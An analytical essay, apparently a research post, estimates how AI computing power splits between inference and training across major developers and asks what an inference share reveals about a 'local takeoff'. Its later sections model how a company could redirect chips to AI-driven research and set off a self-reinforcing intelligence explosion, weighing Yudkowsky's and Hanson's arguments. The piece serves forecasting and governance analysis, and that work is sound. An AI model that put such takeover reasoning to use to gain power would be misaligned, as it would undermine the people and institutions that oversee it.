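Over a longer period, revenue ties inference to training. A developer with many paying customers can buy more chips, train a better model and attract more customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million for the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. In Epoch AI's illustration of where such growth could lead, two developers that start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total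 triples, would have about 80% within five years.

Customers may also provide training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could apply reinforcement learning directly to user feedback, which would be hard for a developer whose models mostly run on other companies' servers.

Companies can also fund training with money that doesn't come from their AI customers. OpenAI earned about $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If it spent its planned $50 billion for the year evenly, its computing cost $37.5 billion over those months, so at least $15 billion had to come from investors, lenders or cash it already had. Google and Meta can finance training from advertising. A company with rich backers can therefore have a large share of training for years before it has a matching share of inference.

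### Whether large hosts run models more cheaply

Batching makes a busy host cheaper than a quiet one, but in Epoch AI's model a 72-chip rack gets the full benefit with fewer than 900 simultaneous users. Speculative decoding tends to lower that number. It doesn't take much traffic to reach that point. Epoch AI estimates that a rack can produce 400,000 output tokens a second, or about 35 billion a day. With eight input tokens for each output token, the rack would handle about 310 billion tokens a day in total. OpenRouter's customers used about 30 trillion tokens a day in November 2026, so a host with 1% of that traffic, all for one suitable model, could keep a rack close to full.

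Large hosts still have some other advantages. A service that offers fifty models needs enough traffic for each one, and a host with customers around the world can fill its quiet hours more easily. The largest companies can also negotiate better prices or, like Google, design their own chips. These advantages probably matter, but they are much smaller than the sixfold gain from filling a nearly empty rack.

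Developers gain more from scale than companies that only host models. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to serve. If its developer sells 1,000 trillion tokens, training adds $1 per million, for a total of $2. If it sells only 100 trillion, training adds $10, for a total of $11. A company that hosts an open-weight model pays about $1 per million at either volume. High training costs therefore favour a few large developers, but many companies can still host models once the weights are public.

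### Open weights and a lag of three months

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run inference on their own chips. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is one example. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights within days. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that this would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. Moonshot could still sell access itself, and other companies could run the model on servers that Moonshot could never have afforded.

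Hosting K3 still takes a lot of hardware. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so most small businesses would have to rent access to it. Open weights spread inference across many cloud companies and large firms more readily than across businesses of every size.

How much work moves to these hosts depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a capabilities index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

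Other estimates are longer. On its own index, Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the three-month estimate may understate the lag. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

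A three-month lag between closed and open models matters less for routine work than for the hardest work. Once an open model can reliably extract the totals from an accounting firm's invoices, a better closed model adds little, and hosts can compete on price for that work from then on. Suppose AI use were divided evenly among tasks that first became possible in each of the past 24 months. Closed models would be the only option for an eighth of the work with a three-month lag, and for a quarter with a six-month lag. Interconnects also forecasts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation.

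The hardest work has no fixed standard that open models can eventually meet. A company trying to find a security flaw before attackers do, or to discover a better way of training AI, benefits from having the best model now. By the time an open model reaches today's level, closed developers will have better models, and someone else may already have made the discovery. If progress speeds up, the same 93-day lag also means a larger gap in ability. A short lag is therefore much less reassuring about a local takeoff than about competition in ordinary business software.

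Open models are not always cheaper than closed ones, so price gives customers less reason to switch to them than they might expect. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot charged half as much for it as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. Developers of closed models can also compete for routine work by selling smaller models.

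### Licensed hosts and smaller models

A cloud company can host a model that another company developed, even when the weights stay closed. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power and used half of them for customers, and Microsoft served OpenAI's models with another 25 units, Microsoft would have run a third of all customer inference on those models (25 out of 75). In May 2026, Epoch AI gave an upper bound for Microsoft's addition of 50% of OpenAI's own computing power, which would raise Microsoft's share to half under the same assumption. Because these hosts need the developer's permission, licensing spreads inference across more companies while the developer keeps most of its control over the model.

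Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one, can change developers' shares of inference as well as hosts' shares. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that once a frontier model can write out good reasoning, a developer can train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. A company that distills its own model can serve more customers with the same chips, while a rival that distills it gets some of the benefit of a training run it didn't pay for.

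The rival's costs may be low. MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each contained 10,000 output tokens, the whole set would have cost about $3.3 million at the list price of $25 per million tokens. MiniMax still had to train its own models, and Epoch AI considers distilled models more brittle and notes that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Copying is therefore likely to close the gap faster for common, well-defined tasks than for unusual ones.

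### Several suppliers and too few chips

Many customers can use more than one developer's models, as the traffic on routing platforms shows. Suppose a company that sells a coding assistant sends the hardest 20% of its steps to the best model and the rest to one that costs a fifth as much per step. The developer of the best model receives 56% of the spending but handles only 20% of the steps. It could have the largest training run in the industry and still do less than half of this customer's work.

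A shortage of chips has a similar effect, but customers don't choose it. If 60% of customers want the leader's model and the leader has enough chips for only 30% of them, the others must wait, pay more or go elsewhere. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

A chip shortage at first sends the leader's customers to its rivals, but over a longer period it could favour the leader. A developer that earns more from each chip can outbid its rivals for their chips when leases come up for renewal. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the likeliest causes.

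### Ord's argument about compute at the time of use

All of these mechanisms depend on how much of a model's ability comes from training and how much from the computation spent on each answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a shift towards computation per answer would change who benefits from a new model. He used the rule of thumb that increasing computation per answer tenfold improves a model about 0.7 times as much as increasing training computation tenfold. By that rule, matching the gain from a tenfold increase in training takes about 27 times as much computation per answer.

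When each task takes more computation, the developer can run fewer copies at once. If each task took 100 times as much, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million. Ord thought the first human-level systems might even cost more to run than a person's wages, in which case they could not quickly take over large parts of the economy.

He also expected open weights to become less valuable. Downloading a model saves the cost of training it, but the user still pays for every answer, and if answers are expensive, free weights are little help to anyone without chips. Customers with more money could buy better answers. But smaller AI companies might find it easier to compete, since large upfront costs would matter less. Inference is also easier than training to spread across several data centres, so a company wouldn't need one enormous site.

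Ord later added that a developer can't recover these costs through volume. The cost of a training run per customer falls as more people use the model, but if each answer costs ten times as much, a million answers also cost ten times as much. Ord also asked whether the cost of AI agents was growing faster than the length of the tasks they could complete. If so, the best results might resemble Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible at great expense but little about what is practical.

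Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a rising bill per task isn't a problem in itself. Suppose an agent spends $2 on a job that would cost $50 in wages, and its successor spends $16 on a job that would cost $400. The bill is eight times as high, but it's still 4% of the wages. Ord's concern applies if the successor needs $160, which is 40%. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 kept this percentage low, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, its charts illustrate the distinction with made-up data, so they don't show how common each kind of progress is.

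Epoch AI accepts that the newest abilities can be expensive, but replies that they don't stay so. It estimated that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI's September 2026 report on the price of AI found a faster decline across five benchmarks, of 13-fold a year.

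At that rate, a task that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in about 22 months. Ord's problem is therefore temporary under ordinary competition. In a rapid takeoff, though, 22 months could be most of the period that matters, and mainly those who could pay for the chips would have the new ability during that time. The replies therefore weaken his argument about the economy as a whole more than his argument about the first users of a new model.

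### Expected inference shares

Each mechanism implies a different relationship between a company's share of the world's inference and its share of the computation used for training:

| Mechanism | Expected share of inference, compared with share of training |
|---|---|
| Copies run on the training chips | Similar after a training run, if the developer keeps the chips and doesn't use them for more research |
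| Balanced spending | Within a factor of about two for developers that host their own models |
| Closed weights | Similar for developers with enough customers, whose rivals can't host the same model |
| Revenue pays for training | Inference share rises first and training share follows |
| Batching | Lower for hosts that can't fill a rack, with little effect on anyone larger |
| Open weights | Higher for hosts that train nothing, and lower for the developer if the count is by host |
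| Licensed hosting | Unchanged in a count by developer, but lower for the developer in a count by host |
| Distillation | Higher for developers that train on a rival's outputs |
| Several suppliers | Lower for the leading developer, especially in tokens |
| Chip scarcity | Lower for the leading developer until it obtains more chips |
| More computation per answer | Closer to the company's share of chips than to its share of training |

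## Comparing inference shares with training shares: a worked estimate

The latest computing-power estimates covering all five of the largest AI developers are for the end of 2025. At that point, the top three probably had about 83% of the group's inference and 66% of its training, so inference was more concentrated within the group. With everyone else's chips included, training is probably more concentrated than inference, because much of the capacity outside the group seems to run models that somebody else trained or that took little computation to train.

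### The formula and its inputs

Each developer needs two numbers: its computing power (*C*), in H100-equivalents, and the fraction of it that serves customers (*f*).

inference share = *C* × *f* ÷ the sum of *C* × *f* for all users

training share = *C* × (1 − *f*) ÷ the sum of *C* × (1 − *f*) for all users

"Training" here means all research compute, including internal inference, because developers rarely report final training runs separately. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and used half of them (870,000) to serve customers and the other half for training. With the central values below, the five developers together used 2.56 million for inference and 3.57 million for training, so OpenAI had 34% of the inference compute and 24% of the training compute.

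If every developer had the same *f*, each developer's inference share and training share would both equal its share of the chips. Any difference between the two rankings therefore comes from differences in *f*. Only OpenAI's and Anthropic's values of *f* (50% and 40%) come from reported spending.

SpaceX's securities filing provides some support for SpaceXAI's value of 20%. Epoch AI reports that the company's "infrastructure and cloud computing" expenses rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion for research and $412 million for serving users, which is 22% of the combined increase. But these figures are increases rather than totals, and they include the social network X, so 20% is only a rough central value.

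Google doesn't publish how much of DeepMind's computing goes to inference. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's part of the cloud business uses about 600,000 H100-equivalents, mostly for businesses using Gemini. That is 38% of DeepMind's total before counting the Gemini app and search summaries, so 50% seems a reasonable central value. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies a lower share, because it assigns so many chips to DeepMind's research that only 13% of the total would be left for inference. The low value of 30% is a compromise between the two.

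The value for Meta is a guess. The company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised the new AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", which suggests research had priority.

| Developer | *f*: low, central, high | Source of *f* | Inference share | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40%, 50%, 60% | Reported | 34% (29–38%) | 24% (20–28%) |
| Google DeepMind | 30%, 50%, 70% | Assumed | 31% (21–38%) | 22% (15–28%) |
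| Anthropic | 30%, 40%, 50% | Reported | 19% (15–22%) | 20% (17–23%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 10%, 30%, 50% | Assumed | 12% (4–18%) | 20% (15–24%) |
| SpaceXAI | 10%, 20%, 40% | Partly reported | 5% (2–9%) | 14% (11–15%) |

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the central values are reported, and the low and high values are assumptions. The ranges in brackets come from changing one developer's *f* at a time. A higher *f* raises that developer's inference share and lowers its training share.

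Inference looks more concentrated because Meta and SpaceXAI, with fewer customers for their models, seem to have used most of their chips for research. Smaller developers with published accounts also spent more on research compute than on inference. In Epoch AI's spending data, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, which gives an *f* of 21%. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, for an *f* of 5%.

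The order could still be wrong. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all at their low values while Meta and SpaceXAI were at their high ones, the top-three share would be 73% for inference and 77% for training. This is possible but unlikely, because all five values would have to be off in the direction that favours this result.

Counting internal inference as inference makes less difference. If 30% of every developer's research consisted of running models, reclassifying that work as inference would lower the top-three share of inference from 83% to 78%. The training shares would stay the same, since every developer would lose the same fraction of its research.

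### Adding the rest of the world

Of the world's 16 million operating H100-equivalents, 9.9 million are outside the five developers, and nobody has published how much of those chips' time went to inference. The table shows two cases, one assuming 50% and the other 80%. Both assume that no single outside user was large enough to enter the top three.

| | Largest share of inference | Largest share of training | Top three, inference | Top three, training |
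|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers alone | 34% | 24% | 83% | 66% |
| World, if others spend 50% on inference | 12% | 10% | 28% | 28% |
| World, if others spend 80% on inference | 8% | 16% | 20% | 43% |

OpenAI has the largest share in every case. The top three's shares of inference and training are equal when outsiders spend about 51% of their chip time on inference. If the true figure is higher, training is more concentrated than inference, and at 80% the top three's share of training is twice their share of inference. If it is lower, inference is more concentrated.

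It is more likely to be above, because most of the known outside uses, from recommender systems to open-weight hosting, consist of running finished models. Smaller developers push the figure down, but each is tiny by comparison. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If their cost per chip was the same as Anthropic's, those two had fewer than 120,000 H100-equivalents in total, and it would take about 40 such pairs to fill half of the outside capacity.

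The assumption about the top three is less secure. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far. Chinese companies together owned about 5% of the world's AI computing power, so a Chinese developer would have had to rent a lot of capacity abroad to reach OpenAI's size. Microsoft's and Amazon's own labs are harder to rule out.

### Which unknown matters most

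A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to measure how far the result moves. Here the result is the gap between the top three's share of the world's training and their share of its inference. If outsiders spend 65% of their chip time on inference, halfway between the two assumptions, the top three have 34% of training and 24% of inference, a gap of 10 points.

| Input | Range tried | Gap (percentage points) |
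|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' fraction for inference | 50% to 80% | −1 to 22 |
| DeepMind's *f* | 70% to 30% | 8 to 16 |
| OpenAI's *f* | 60% to 40% | 7 to 13 |
| Anthropic's *f* | 50% to 30% | 9 to 12 |
| DeepMind's computing power | 2.55 to 1.01 million | 10 to 12 |
| Operating chips worldwide | 12 to 16 million | 9 to 10 |

The outsiders' fraction moves the gap by 23 points, nearly three times as much as DeepMind's *f*, the next most important input. It is also the only input that can make the gap negative, which would mean inference was more concentrated than training.

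An input can greatly affect the sizes of the shares but have little effect on the gap between inference and training shares. When DeepMind's total computing power is varied across its range, the top three's share of inference moves from 20% to 30%. Their share of training moves by a similar amount, so the gap hardly changes.

### Evidence from known training runs

Public information about individual models provides a check on the training shares that doesn't depend on spending data. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by June 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10²⁶, and projects about ten by 2026. In a typical year, only about three notable models used more than a tenth as much computation as the largest.

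Training therefore looks widely spread at 10²⁵ FLOP and very concentrated near the frontier. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as its threshold for models that may pose systemic risk, so a regulator counting those models would see a much less concentrated industry than someone looking only at the frontier.

Epoch AI reports that the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, is Grok 4, also from xAI. SpaceXAI can still have the smallest training share of the five, as estimated above, because a developer's largest run is a poor guide to its total research compute. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. If they took the same share of its research chips in late 2025, they used an average of 87,000 H100-equivalents. If SpaceXAI's final runs took 20% of its research chips, they used 99,000, more than OpenAI's, even though SpaceXAI had little more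 than half of OpenAI's research compute.

Any of the five developers could probably have trained a model of Grok 4's size. OpenAI would have needed about 17 days and SpaceXAI about a month, assuming each H100-equivalent delivered a fifth of its rated speed and all of a developer's research chips could work on one run. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. This fits the fairly even training shares in the worked estimate, which range from 14% to 24%.

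The record of known runs also has gaps. Closed developers have disclosed little about training since early 2025, so OpenAI, Google or Anthropic may have trained something larger than Grok 4. To find models that might exceed 10²⁵ calculations but had no published figure, Epoch AI searched for those that scored at least as high on tests as the weakest models known to exceed that threshold. This method could include efficiently trained models that used less computation, and it would miss models that were never made public.

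Chip time also differs from the number of calculations. Epoch AI notes that final runs keep the hardware busier than experiments do. If two developers spend the same amount on research, the one that runs more experiments could therefore perform fewer calculations.

#### The largest clusters

The largest data centre in Epoch AI's data is the Amazon campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It has 1.1 gigawatts of power, a capital cost of $35 billion and about 700,000 H100-equivalents, up from about 470,000 at the end of 2025. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000 and is probably also for Anthropic. SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites had 554,000 between them, nearly 90% of its computing power. OpenAI's computing power was more spread out, and its largest dedicated site, in Abilene, Texas, was less powerful than the Indiana campus.

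Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's largest sites are bigger than OpenAI's, although OpenAI had more research compute than either company. A big site makes a single very large run easier, but experiments can run almost anywhere. Cluster size is also weak evidence about training because the same buildings can serve customers. Even Meta's cluster of 100,000 H100s, built to train its Llama 4 models, seems to have been larger than any single run needed. The biggest run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000.

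### Countries with training chips and countries without them

All of these clusters are in the United States. The country has produced over half of the models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, and China has produced about a quarter. Inference is spread over more countries, partly because its hardware requirements are lower. A large training run requires thousands of recent chips that can exchange results quickly, but a single older chip can run a small trained model.

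In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins surveyed where the largest cloud providers offer AI chips and used this difference to sort countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training advanced models, the "Compute South" has chips better suited to running models trained elsewhere, and the "Compute Desert" has no AI chips in public clouds.

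"Compute North vs. Compute South" categorises countries by which types of chip are available, not how many, so its categories can't show a country's share of the world's inference. They also leave out private data centres, such as SpaceXAI's. A country in the Compute South may send most of its requests to American servers because the best closed models run there.

A wider geographical spread also doesn't mean more companies are involved. If one cloud provider opened small data centres in 20 countries, inference would be more spread out even as that provider's share rose. A government could still gain some control over what happens on its territory, including the power to shut a site down, but it would need much better chips to train a competing model.

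### The same comparison by host and by chip owner

Counting by host changes the inference shares but barely changes the training shares, because developers normally run their own training, even on rented chips, while cloud companies run a good part of the inference. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models used up to 435,000 H100-equivalents and that Claude on other companies' services used about 119,000.

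Adding Microsoft's copies to the work of the five developers and counting the same inference both ways gives:

| | Largest share of inference | Top three, inference | Largest share of training | Top three, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By developer | OpenAI, 44% | 86% | OpenAI, 24% | 66% |
| By host | OpenAI or Google, 29–30% | 70–74% | OpenAI, 24% | 66% |

The host figures are ranges because the split of Claude traffic among Amazon, Google and Microsoft is unknown. Crediting Microsoft with the servers it runs lowers OpenAI's share by about 15 points. Measured by host, inference is still slightly more concentrated than training, but most of the gap disappears. Including all the hosts of open-weight models would lower the shares further.

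By chip owner, the difference between inference and training nearly disappears. Suppose the 1.84 million H100-equivalents that Google was running outside DeepMind divided their time as outsiders' chips do in the two assumptions above. Google then owned the chips behind 22% or 23% of the world's inference and 20% or 21% of its training. (Anthropic rented some of the 1.84 million, but allowing for its research-heavy use changes these figures by only a couple of points.)

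A large owner of AI computing power tends to have similar shares of inference and training because it has many kinds of tenant. Some mostly train models and others mostly serve customers, so the owner's mix of work ends up close to the world's. A developer has only its own mix, so its two shares can differ more. The top three owners held at least 48% of the world's AI computing power, and since there is no sign that any of them specialised, that is a fair guess for their share of both inference and training. The top three developers had 20% to 28% of the inference and 28% to 43% of the training.

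### Changes by late 2026

Anthropic has probably gained the most since then. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Its use of chips grew less than its spending, because about $5 billion of the $9.9 billion third-quarter expense went to short-term capacity at higher prices. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, up from 1.4 for Anthropic and 1.9 for OpenAI.

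The lease of Colossus 1 shows how one contract can change the shares. If we move its roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic and leave everything else as it was at the end of 2025, the top three's share of the five developers' training rises from 66% to 72%, with Anthropic drawing level with OpenAI, and their share of inference rises from 83% to 86%. If Anthropic instead used the whole site to serve customers, the top three would have 71% of training and 87% of inference. Training becomes more concentrated either way because the chips move from a developer outside the top three to one inside it.

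Anthropic has since agreed to rent much more from SpaceX, in a series of deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic has also built software that spreads its work across different clouds and four makes of chip, which probably makes it easier to switch capacity between research and customers. An *f* measured in one quarter could therefore be out of date by the next.

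Shares counted by chip owner may also change. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will find the land and power and manage data centres for Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay them $125.2 billion over five-year leases. If those partners own the chips, part of Anthropic's work will no longer count toward Amazon's or Google's share. Forlini notes that Anthropic wants to depend less on cloud companies that also compete with it.

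If the five developers quadrupled their computing power in 2026 while the world's tripled, roughly as in 2025, they would end the year with about half of all operating chips. With the same values of *f*, the top three would have 29% to 39% of the world's inference and 36% to 50% of its training. These are projections from the 2025 estimate, and the leases from SpaceX alone could change them by several percentage points.

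Replacing them with a real estimate would require each developer's computing power at the end of 2026 and a current value of *f*, especially for Google and Meta. The estimate would also need to include the Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, but China's official token count was nearly a third of the estimated world total in spring 2026. Cheap models and low prices could account for much of that difference, but without figures for ByteDance's chips, it is impossible to tell whether the company belongs in the top three for inference.

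## Judging what an inference share says about a local takeoff

A company that runs much of the world's AI work might redirect that work to its own research, improve its models faster than its rivals and end up with an even larger share. This is the main argument connecting inference shares to a local takeoff, the rapid rise inside one organisation that Yudkowsky expected and Hanson doubted. A measured share is evidence only for the first step, that the company runs much of the world's AI work. The rest depends on contracts, how much extra labour speeds up research and how quickly rivals catch up.

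### From a large share to a growing lead

The argument has four steps, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The company runs a large share of the world's AI work. To establish this, an analyst needs its share of chip-hours, counted by who decides how the chips are used.
2. It can redirect the work to its own research. The evidence would be its contracts with customers and chip owners, and ideally a case in which it moved many chips quickly.
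3. The extra AI labour makes its models improve faster. This needs a measurement of how much research speeds up when a developer adds AI labour and changes nothing else.
4. Faster progress gives it a larger share. For this, rivals must fail to copy the improvements within a few months, and the company must either obtain more chips or get more work out of the ones it has.

Even the first step was only partly in place at the end of 2025, when OpenAI, the largest developer, probably ran 8% to 12% of the world's inference.

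The third step has the most theory behind it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a model, borrowed from growth economics, in which AI research labour equals the computing power devoted to research (*C*) multiplied by the efficiency of the AI (*A*). Efficiency then improves at this speed:

speed of progress = constant × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

λ is 1 if twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. β is larger when good ideas become hard to find faster.

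Suppose a developer quadruples *C* by taking chips from its customers. Progress becomes four times as fast if λ is 1, and twice as fast if λ is 0.5. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky considered an AI that would improve only 10 times as fast with 10,000 times the computing power. That corresponds to a λ of 0.25, so quadrupling *C* would speed progress up by only about 40%.

Whether the gains feed on themselves depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, each improvement adds enough labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If β is larger, the extra chips bring a burst of progress that gradually fades. The same reallocation could therefore start a runaway process or give a one-off boost. (The model may be too cautious, because it covers gains in efficiency and leaves out gains in how well the AIs think.)

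### Two developers with the same 30% share

In a hypothetical world where all inference takes 100 units of chips, two developers, Elm and Fir, use 30 units each, and other companies use the remaining 40 to serve customers.

| Units of chips used for | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Customers on cloud partners' servers | 8 | 2 |
| Customers with guaranteed capacity | 12 | 3 |
| Other customers and free users | 7 | 4 |
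| The developer's own research | 3 | 21 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

Elm's customers choose nearly all the work its models do, such as insurance claims or homework, while Fir's staff choose most of the work Fir's models do. If λ is 0.5 and their models are equally good, Fir's research moves about 2.6 times as fast as Elm's. The 30% share includes all running work, whoever chose it, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

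An estimate based on sales would be worse, because it would make Fir look a third as large as Elm even though Fir is closer to a local takeoff. Only 76 of the 100 units serve customers, so if everyone charges the same price per unit, Elm would appear to have 36% of the market and Fir 12%.

Elm could try to catch up by moving chips to research. The easiest to move are the 7 units that serve free users and customers without guarantees. That would give its research 10 units and make it 1.8 times as fast as before, but still about 30% slower than Fir's. To match Fir, Elm would have to break promises to customers or persuade its cloud partners to give up their servers.

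OpenAI looked more like Elm than Fir at the end of 2025, since internal work made up between 9% and 38% of its inference. It was probably becoming more like Elm, because Epoch AI found that research had taken a larger share of OpenAI's computing power in 2024.

#### What limits redirection

Contracts matter most for chips in cloud partners' servers, where the partner usually decides what runs. Customers with guaranteed capacity would probably demand compensation if a developer cut them off.

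Lost revenue limits what a developer can do with the other chips. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar of computing cost in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, taking $1 billion worth of capacity away from paying customers would cost it at least $2 billion in revenue, and probably more, because some of its computing cost was for research. The customers might not come back. If hospitals or banks had come to depend on the model, the government might also intervene.

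OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so the owners can't easily take them back during a takeoff that lasts months. But the rent is due whether or not the chips earn revenue. A developer that moved most of its leased chips to research would need investors to cover the rent. Investors might do so willingly if they believed a takeoff had begun, so rent could limit this shift least during a takeoff.

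Customers also help to pay for research. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI selling something so popular that half of its rented computers would earn enough to cover the rent on all of them, leaving the rest free for other work. OpenAI's even split between customers and research in 2025 looks rather like this, except that its revenue of $13.1 billion didn't cover its cloud spending of $16.3 billion.

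### Dispersed customers and open models

On Hanson's view, the same evidence suggests a global takeoff. Thousands of businesses choose what the models do, open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, and some customers switch developers within weeks. In such a market, a useful improvement spreads before its inventor can build much of a lead.

Hanson (2017) argued in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that the local scenario requires one small team to become better at either innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, including other AI teams. It isn't enough for machines to become very smart soon, or for an economy full of them to grow very fast. Hanson also argued that people already control powerful organisations through law, competition, social norms and politics. The US government's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced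 models within hours or days, fits this argument well.

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* adds a reason to expect many suppliers. Firms tend to make something themselves when it needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, buying it is usually more efficient, which keeps firms smaller. Hanson sees a similar idea in a proposal by the technology researcher Eric Drexler. In that proposal, AI consists of many narrow services, often from separate firms, and improving an AI is a separate service from using one.

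A later essay, *What are reasonable AI fears?*, lists three things that are each quite rare: very sudden technical advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But a reader replied that sudden advances and broad improvements probably go together, because an AI that could improve itself would bring both. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would be 1%.

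The best reply to Hanson is that the leading developers are no longer small. He once calculated that even twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would not be enough for a tiny team to overtake the world. But suppose a developer has 12% of the world's AI chips, which is within the range for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Everyone else has 7.3 times as many, so the developer could match all other AI in the world by doubling the effectiveness of each chip fewer than three times. It would have to keep those improvements to itself, and it would still face the rest of the human economy, but it would need far less improvement than Hanson's argument assumes.

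Open models may also offer less protection than their short average lag suggests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025 and that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A host that has a model's weights for free but no spare chips to run it on can't do much to stop a leader. In cybersecurity, which bears directly on Hanson's worry about theft, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October.

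Drexler's critics doubted that AI would stay divided into narrow services. Rohin Shah, one of the critics Hanson quotes, expected a single unified agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one. The largest models of 2026 support Shah so far, since the same model may write software, answer customers and prove theorems. Hanson could fairly answer that several firms sell such models, so one firm need not do most of the work even if one model can do many jobs.

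### A small lead inside one laboratory

Yudkowsky's argument implies that market shares could be nearly irrelevant. He expected a sharp jump once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, because it could then improve the process that was improving it. He compared this to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction dies out below a critical point and grows above it.

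This could favour a small company. Suppose a large developer starts with 100 improvements to its AI, and every 10 improvements lead to 9 more in the next round. A small rival starts with only 10, but its AI has passed the critical point, so every 10 lead to 11 more. The large developer's total levels off near 1,000, while the rival's overtakes it in the 25th round and keeps growing. An observer would not have predicted this from the two companies' sales, or even from their chips.

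The length of each round matters a great deal. If each of the 25 rounds takes a week, the rival wins in less than six months. If each requires a three-month training run, the rival needs more than six years, and the large developer has ample time to find or copy whatever the rival is doing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinitely steep unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A small company would find it especially hard to shorten its rounds, because training and testing go faster with more chips.

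Hanson gave further reasons for doubt in the passage that Muehlhauser quotes. In 60 years of AI research, high-level design had made only a modest difference to performance, and progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. If that is still true, a clever idea without many chips won't keep a company ahead for long. (Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the studies Hanson cites are weaker than his confident wording suggests.)

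Chips also matter more in Yudkowsky's comparison than they first appear to. Adding uranium can push a pile past the critical point without any other change, and he thought extra computing power could do the same for an AI that was already improving slowly. If two developers have equally good models just below that point, the one with more chips to redirect would probably cross it first. An internal lead could therefore matter more than market share, but a large share of chips is one of the likelier ways to get one.

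### AI labour as a source of power

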